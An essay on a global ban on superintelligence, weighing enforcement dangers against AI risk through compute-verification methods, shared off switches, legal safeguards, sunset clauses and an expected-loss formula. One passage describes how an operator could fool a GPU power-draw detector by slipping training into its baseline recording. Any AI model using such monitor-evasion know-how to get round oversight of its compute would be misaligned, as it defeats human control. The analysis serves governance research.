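The damage to science and the danger of tyranny depend on how much the enforcers can see and what they can do on their own. Engineers are working on checks that reveal little beyond whether someone broke a rule. Governments could share control of the off switches or limit the enforcers by law. Most of these safeguards would make the ban slower to enforce or easier to break.

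### Checking a data center without reading its secrets

An inspector who can read everything on a company's chips could steal its models or hand its customers' conversations to the police. The inspector only needs to know whether the chips did anything forbidden. Peter Barnett and Scher expect governments to accept monitoring more readily if it is minimally invasive.

One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. During training, the company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model and records which data it used next. A checker later picks a few stretches, repeats them from the saved copies and compares the results. These may differ slightly even if the company didn't cheat, so *OVIG* (2026) proposes a way to tell ordinary numerical variation from cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and puts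 proofs of training based on such records among those that still need research.

Whoever repeats a company's work to check it needs the company's model and data, which the company wants to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the data center and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. If they later challenged some of them, the company would have to send the original data to a separate secure facility, which would repeat the work and check it without showing the data to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical fiber would let the company see everything the inspectors received.

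The inspectors would need to challenge relatively few records. If a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching the company, however many records there were. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far the device is only a design. It is meant to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving the building, and would not stop the computation itself.

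Zero-knowledge proofs are a more elegant solution, because they let a company prove that it followed a rule without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that in early 2025 these proofs still took an enormous amount of extra computation and didn't hide a model's architecture. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a kind of proof that takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it covers only running a finished model. Proving that a model computed its answer correctly also doesn't show whether the user asked about taxes or about better ways to train AI.

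Inspectors could learn even less by measuring only electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He taught a program to recognize permitted work, then hid episodes of training among that work. The program detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a second test to separate them from real violations.

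A worse weakness of the sensor is that inspectors must first record permitted work on the company's own chips, and the company can cheat during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level was enough to make the program miss one kind of hidden training, without setting off extra alarms that would reveal the cheating. Somebody would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson also used a small model and didn't test an operator who adapted to the detector.

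A more ambitious plan is to build inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. In one design that Ansari describes, a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the AI chip's inputs and outputs, and can confirm that the owner kept to the agreed rules. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread after chip firms had developed them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that getting companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to take part is a harder problem than the engineering.

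The rules on these chips could be updated to cover new kinds of AI. But an official who controlled the updates could add rules that had nothing to do with superintelligence, and the chips would enforce those just as reliably. Governments would need to guard the power to change the rules at least as carefully as the data.

### Hidden chips

All of these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the safeguards in eight treaty proposals. They conclude that if dangerous systems came to need less computing power, inspectors could still monitor declared chips, because they would already be watching each one, but finding hidden chips would eventually become intractable.

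Epoch AI has reportedly traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Finding the unknown owners would take an investigation, and nobody knows how to make one that reveals only a yes-or-no answer.

The search might be temporary, though. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. A legislature could therefore let the search powers expire after a few years and keep the less intrusive checks on declared chips. Governments would need the search powers back if better training methods made small, undeclared clusters dangerous.

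### Sharing the off switch

A remote off switch would stop a violator quickly, but whoever held it could also threaten every company and public service that relied on the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Scher and colleagues mention some ways to divide control, but their draft treaty doesn't require them.

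The simplest proposal for dividing enforcement power is a pair of switches with which the United States and China could shut off each other's data centers. Another is chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. In one design, thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip count down an allowance and block essential functions when it runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari thinks such off-switches still need research. A related idea is to require several parties to sign off on each training run. He rates it as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

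How safe a shared switch is depends on how many states must agree to use it. Suppose that five states share one, that each has a 5% chance of coming under a government that would abuse it, and that each has a 20% chance of wanting to protect a particular violator. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Who can switch chips off | Chance that the switch falls into abusive hands | Chance that the violator's chips stay on |
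|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three states | 0.1% | 6% |
| Only all five together | 0.00003% | 67% |

These numbers are invented. Allies also don't decide independently, so three governments would be more likely to be abusive at once than in the table. Still, requiring a majority greatly reduces the danger of abuse without letting most violators escape enforcement. MIRI's council couldn't use this option at first because it would start with two members. It would have to either let each government act alone or give each a veto, which that government could use to protect itself.

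The third idea is to keep important chips in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner's government left the treaty. This needs no new technology, but it requires a host country that both sides trust and neither can bully. A government will also hesitate to put its chips where another country can seize them if it remembers 2022, when Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it held in Belgium.

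### What the law could forbid

Policing could stay national. Under Article IX of the draft, each country's agency would punish researchers who broke the rules, so nobody would face a world police force. The technical body would rely mainly on members' intelligence services rather than build its own. This would make it harder for one organisation to dominate everybody. But a government could be lenient with its own scientists, and people in a dictatorship would get no protection from their local courts.

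A narrow mandate should also limit what officials do with the information they collect. The draft requires challenge inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. A ban on using this information in tax, trade or ordinary criminal cases would make the inspectorate less useful to a political police, though officials would sometimes have to ignore a crime they came across.

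The draft has no court. Article XI sends complaints to the Executive Council, so the governments that approve inspections also judge whether somebody misused them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, encourages members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days because AI moves quickly, but an international court can take years. One compromise would let officials stop a training run at once and give its owner a court hearing within a month. Some guilty owners would win their hearings and resume training. The court would also have to hear both sides, unlike the secret American court that approved the NSA's collection of phone records after hearing only from the government.

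Enforcement decisions would be easier to challenge if they were published. The draft already requires a public statement for attacks on AI projects. Officials who forbid a line of research could publish something similar, perhaps with the technical details removed. The IAEA publishes detailed reports on nuclear programmes although its staff must protect industrial secrets. But people running a secret project might learn where to look from even a vague notice, so some decisions would have to stay secret for a while.

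Whistleblower protection is unusual because it both helps enforcement and limits it. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. But these protections are mainly for people who report forbidden AI work to the coalition or a member government. An inspector who told a newspaper that colleagues were spying on political opponents would have no clear protection. Edward Snowden went to the press to expose the phone-records programme. Extending the protection to people like him would risk leaks of dangerous methods, but without it, most reports would be about violations of the ban rather than abuses by its enforcers.

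### Expiry dates and conditions for ending the ban

MIRI's draft has no end date, so the ban continues if the council disagrees about ending it. With a sunset clause, the ban would instead end on a set date unless the council renewed it. With two members who must both agree, either could end the ban by voting against renewal.

Suppose governments vote to renew a ban 95% of the time while it works well, and half the time once officials have begun to abuse it. The effect of requiring renewal depends on how often they vote.

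| Time between renewals | Chance that a well-run ban survives the vote in its 50th year | Average wait before an abusive ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 7.5 years |
| 10 years | 77% | 15 years |
| 25 years | 90% | 37.5 years |

Frequent votes end an abusive ban five times as fast as rare ones, but they also give a good ban a 40% chance of ending within 50 years. No choice of interval avoids this trade-off. For someone who thinks a single lapse could kill everyone, a 60% chance that a good ban survives is far too low. Someone who mainly fears the enforcers may think 37.5 years is too long to wait for an abusive ban to end. The table's figures also depend on the enforcers letting the vote go ahead. A sunset clause can stop a gradual drift towards tyranny, but not a regime that no longer obeys the law.

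A fixed end date has another drawback. As it approached, governments would prepare for the race that might follow, and they would have less and less future cooperation to lose by cheating early.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more durable, but countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs.

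Governments could instead end the ban when the world met certain conditions. If the treaty itself listed these conditions, perhaps ones like those Scher and colleagues suggest, officials would find it harder to keep inventing new ones. But people today might pick the wrong test, and a dangerous system might pass it. Somebody would also have to judge the results, and a panel from outside the enforcing authority would have less reason to prolong the ban.

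Different powers could also expire at different times. Under the INF Treaty, the ban on missiles outlasted the inspections of missile plants by 18 years. An AI treaty could keep its limit on training in force indefinitely but require officials to get new approval every few years for searches, interviews and restrictions on publishing. If they failed to get it, the ban would be weaker but would remain in force.

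### Resilience instead of a ban

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments are wrong to pursue nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can get powerful AI. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement to need "increasingly draconian measures". They also argue that nonproliferation leaves society with a single line of defence, which fails everywhere at once if somebody leaks a model or finds a cheap way to train one.

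They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the harm when someone misuses AI. The defences they describe don't require anyone to monitor AI researchers. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), points to the early internet, when computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at repairing it, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. To defend against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

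Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This holds for models that anyone can download, but it is too strong for frontier training, which still needs thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Their argument is most convincing about abilities that already exist.

Scher and colleagues reply that defenders can't stop every attack in time. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually prevail, attackers may strike before the defenses are in place. When AI companies found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, for example, safer standards already existed, but the companies hadn't finished adopting them.

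Peter Barnett and Scher add that resilience has to work in every important field. Defenders with a 95% chance of success in each of ten independent fields would have only about a 60% chance of succeeding in all of them. Threats of retaliation wouldn't make up for this shortfall, because some terrorists are willing to die.

The two sides differ mostly about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence, but they are more worried about people who use AI for their own ends. Screening DNA orders can stop a terrorist who has a chatbot, but is much less likely to stop a system that can out-plan the screening's designers.

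Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. The measures in three of the groups would help whatever AI turns out to be, and they include stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government and early warning systems. Supporters of a ban could adopt all of these. The fourth group, which includes releasing powerful models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it only cautiously for now.

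They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and legislatures to work together, while restricting a few companies takes only one decision. A government with a ban might be tempted to neglect resilience further. If a breakthrough then made training cheap enough to defeat the ban, people would have few other defences against the new systems.

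## How can the danger of the ban be weighed against the danger it removes?

Even with good safeguards, a ban would keep some of its dangers, and anyone deciding whether to support one has to compare them with the danger of superintelligence. A simple formula can't settle the matter, but it does show which disagreements change the answer. It compares building superintelligence now with banning it indefinitely, and it needs five numbers:

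- a, the chance that building superintelligence now ends in permanent catastrophe;
- b, the chance that enforcing the ban produces a permanent tyranny;
- c, the chance that the ban fails and somebody builds superintelligence anyway;
- a′, the chance of permanent catastrophe in that case;
- L, the share of the future's value that humanity loses if the ban holds forever.

Count a permanent catastrophe or a permanent tyranny as the loss of everything. The ban then does better than building now when

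b + (1 − b) × [c × a′ + (1 − c) × L] < a.

The left side is the share of the future that humanity can expect to lose under a ban. Suppose that a is 20%, b is 5%, c is 50% and a′ is 10%. a′ is lower than a because researchers would have used the extra time to make AI safer. If humanity would lose nothing from a permanent ban itself (L = 0), the left side is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 10%. That is half the risk of building now, so the ban is better. If L is 30%, the left side rises to 24% and the ban is worse. The two options are equal when L is about 22%.

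These inputs are illustrative, and the evidence for each is thin. But if b is larger than a, the ban does worse, whatever the other numbers are.

### What a permanent ban would cost

L depends partly on a person's ethics. It might be near 100% for someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in settling other galaxies with the help of superintelligence, and near zero for someone who mainly wants people to go on living decent lives.

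Matthew Barnett thinks longtermists are too confident about such numbers. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he lists the assumptions behind Bostrom's old argument that slightly reducing existential risk can justify an enormous delay. The argument assumes that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one, that existing people can be replaced at no moral cost, that the distant future counts as much as the present, and that the delay won't make the eventual civilisation any less valuable. Barnett finds the last assumption especially weak. He asks why people should worry so much about giving AI the right values if human values could survive a million years of cultural and biological change.

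L can be very large even for someone who ignores future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes people alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years on average. A permanent ban would therefore take away 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%, of the years they could have had. Launching superintelligence at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

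The value of L also depends on nobody ever lifting the ban. Suppose instead that, if the ban doesn't fail, it has a 50% chance of ending safely, meaning that governments lift it once the risk from superintelligence is down to 2%. The expected loss if the ban doesn't fail is then 16% rather than 30%. The total expected loss falls from 24% to 17%, which is lower than the expected loss from building now. With these numbers, a safe ending has to be only about 30% likely to justify the ban.

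### Where the main positions fall

The table applies the formula to the main positions, with c at 50% and a′ at half of a. Only a few of the inputs come from the people who hold those positions. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, Scott Alexander gave estimates of 20% and 50% in 2023, and the 97% comes from Bostrom's assumptions. The other inputs are rough translations of each person's arguments into numbers.

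| Position | a | b | L | Expected loss under a ban | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 95% | 2% | 10% | 30% | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues, if the risk is only 10% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 9% | Ban, barely |
| Heninger | 20% | 1% | 5% | 8% | Ban |
| Alexander in 2023 | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% | Building now |
| Barnett and Belrose | 5% | 20% | 30% | 33% | Building now |
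| Bostrom, counting only people alive today | 20% | 5% | 97% | 56% | Building now |

Yudkowsky and Soares set a so high that the other numbers hardly affect the comparison. Even with L at 100%, the expected loss under a ban would be 74%, well below 95%. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

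Scher and colleagues argue that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%, for example in the nuclear industry. That is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but in the table the ban barely comes out ahead at 10%, and raising L from 10% to 15% would reverse the result. A ban on superintelligence might also put the rest of the future at risk, which precautions at a nuclear plant don't normally do.

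Jeffrey Heninger, who expects ordinary regulation to be enough, doesn't think a 20% risk of extinction is worth taking to avoid the problems of a future without AI.

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. The ban looks bad if L includes all of his 50% chance of death or serious decline without AI, but a country or a civilisation can recover from decline. If only three fifths of the 50% were permanent, the ban and building now would be equal. Alexander also expects any pause to be temporary. With his numbers and a′ at 10%, the ban does better than building now if it is more than 75% likely to fail, because he fears a permanent ban more than a delayed superintelligence. He wrote that he was willing to consider short or regulatory pauses.

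Barnett objected that banning AI is more radical than banning houses, because a single country that allowed AI could defeat the ban. Alexander answered that hardware and algorithms might improve so slowly under a ban that civilisation would lose the ability to advance at all before AI could run on a laptop. He thought this outcome, though surprising, was more likely than a global police state, so he worries more about stagnation.

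Barnett and Belrose think the danger of the ban is greater than the danger it removes. Barnett accepts that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and would choose the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to justify a police state. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality, and he expected companies to train advanced AI to be kinder than most people.

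Belrose also disputes that a failed ban would make superintelligence safer. *Pause For Thought* reports that she expects a pause to shift the work to less careful developers and to end in a sudden jump in AI abilities. In that case a′ could be higher than a. In the first example, increasing a′ from 10% to 30% raises the ban's expected loss from 10% to 19% even if L is zero, so the ban has almost no advantage over building now.

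Some recent estimates of a are much higher than Barnett's view implied. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

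According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen, but he doesn't conclude that the world needs a lasting ban. The formula leaves out options like this pause. If a limited pause cut the risk from 50% to 20% and had a 1% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, its expected loss would be 21%. With b at 5%, c at 50% and a′ at 25%, the expected loss from a lasting ban would be 31% if L were 30%, and 17% if L were zero. So even people who agree that the risk is 50% could reasonably disagree about which to choose.

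### Bostrom's case for a short pause

The formula also ignores the people who would die during a ban, and Bostrom's recent paper is mostly about them. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence if each year of research makes it safer but some of them die in the meantime.

In his basic model, people should launch superintelligence once the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to

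(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a 19% chance of killing everyone. The table gives the resulting waits for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from a 95% risk |
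|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it fairly slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast, and waiting is often pointless if progress is slow, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. These changes tend to lengthen the waits but don't alter the general pattern.

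He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers could then study that system directly. In his models, the best course is therefore often to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The result depends heavily on whose interests count. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left it out because the text was already so long. His older argument for enormous delays did count future generations. Interests also differ among people alive today, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

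### What the formula leaves out

Both b and c depend on how strictly governments enforce the ban, though the formula treats them as separate numbers. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarianism, which would make b small and c large. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies.

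Suppose that light enforcement means b = 1% and c = 80%, and strict enforcement means b = 15% and c = 20%. If L is zero and a′ is 10%, the expected loss is 9% with light enforcement and 17% with strict enforcement. If a′ is 40%, the expected loss is 33% with light enforcement and 22% with strict enforcement. With these numbers, strict enforcement is worth its dangers only if superintelligence would still be very risky after the ban failed.

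Some of the things that would break a ban would also make superintelligence more dangerous. Somebody might find a training method cheap enough for thousands of small groups to use, or the discovery of a secret military project might start a race. A realistic a′ has to reflect the risk in situations like these, which could be much higher than the risk after an orderly end to the ban.

If the ban fails, a government could also keep the monitoring system and add advanced AI to it. The formula leaves out this danger because it assumes that if enforcement hasn't produced a tyranny by the time the ban fails, it never will. If keeping the system this way led to permanent tyranny in 5% of the cases where superintelligence itself caused no catastrophe, the expected loss in the first example would rise by about two percentage points.

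Building AI can lead to tyranny without any ban, as Scher and colleagues stress, so a person who fears tyranny can't count only the kind that enforcement might cause. Suppose that the 20% in the first example covers only extinction, and that survivors also face a 10% chance of permanent tyranny under whoever controls the superintelligence. The total risk of building now then rises from 20% to 28%. A failed ban leads to superintelligence too, so the same danger raises a′ from 10% to 19%. With L at 30%, the ban's expected loss rises from 24% to 28%, which makes the two options almost exactly equal.

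### Keeping the choice open

Because governments can lift a ban but nobody can undo an extinction, waiting has a value of its own if people expect to learn something important in the meantime.

Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 40% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and nobody can yet tell which. Building it now carries an average risk of 20%. Suppose also that researchers find out which is true during a ban, and governments lift the ban only if superintelligence is harmless. If L is 30%, the expected loss under this policy is 15%, compared with 20% for building now and 30% for never building.

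That advantage is easy to lose. Adding a 5% chance of permanent tyranny raises the expected loss to 19%. Even without any tyranny, if governments failed to lift the ban in half the cases where lifting it was safe, the expected loss would be 22.5%, and building now would be better.

Bostrom suggests that leaders could accept superintelligence in principle but keep postponing its launch, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a minute later. Each new group of leaders might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent this, but Bostrom thinks the danger would be greater if an international body had broad control over the timing, as MIRI's Executive Council would.

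A company that delays development to work on safety can wait only until a competitor catches up. A well-enforced global ban has no such limit, since nobody can continue the work elsewhere. Bostrom thinks the danger of a permanent ban is greater if a political campaign has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Global enforcement and stigma can therefore make a ban harder to end, even as they help it hold.

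wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be difficult to restart after a pause. This is almost the opposite of the worry that ending a ban would release years of progress at once. Both could be right, depending on how long the ban lasts, since chips and money might still be plentiful after a short ban but gone after a long one.

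Governments can also lose the option of a ban by waiting. Chips spread in the meantime and, as Scher and colleagues warn, states have time to build secret data centers. Bostrom worries about acting too soon, because people who decide an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that would have helped more.

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they doubt it would be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier than it looks.
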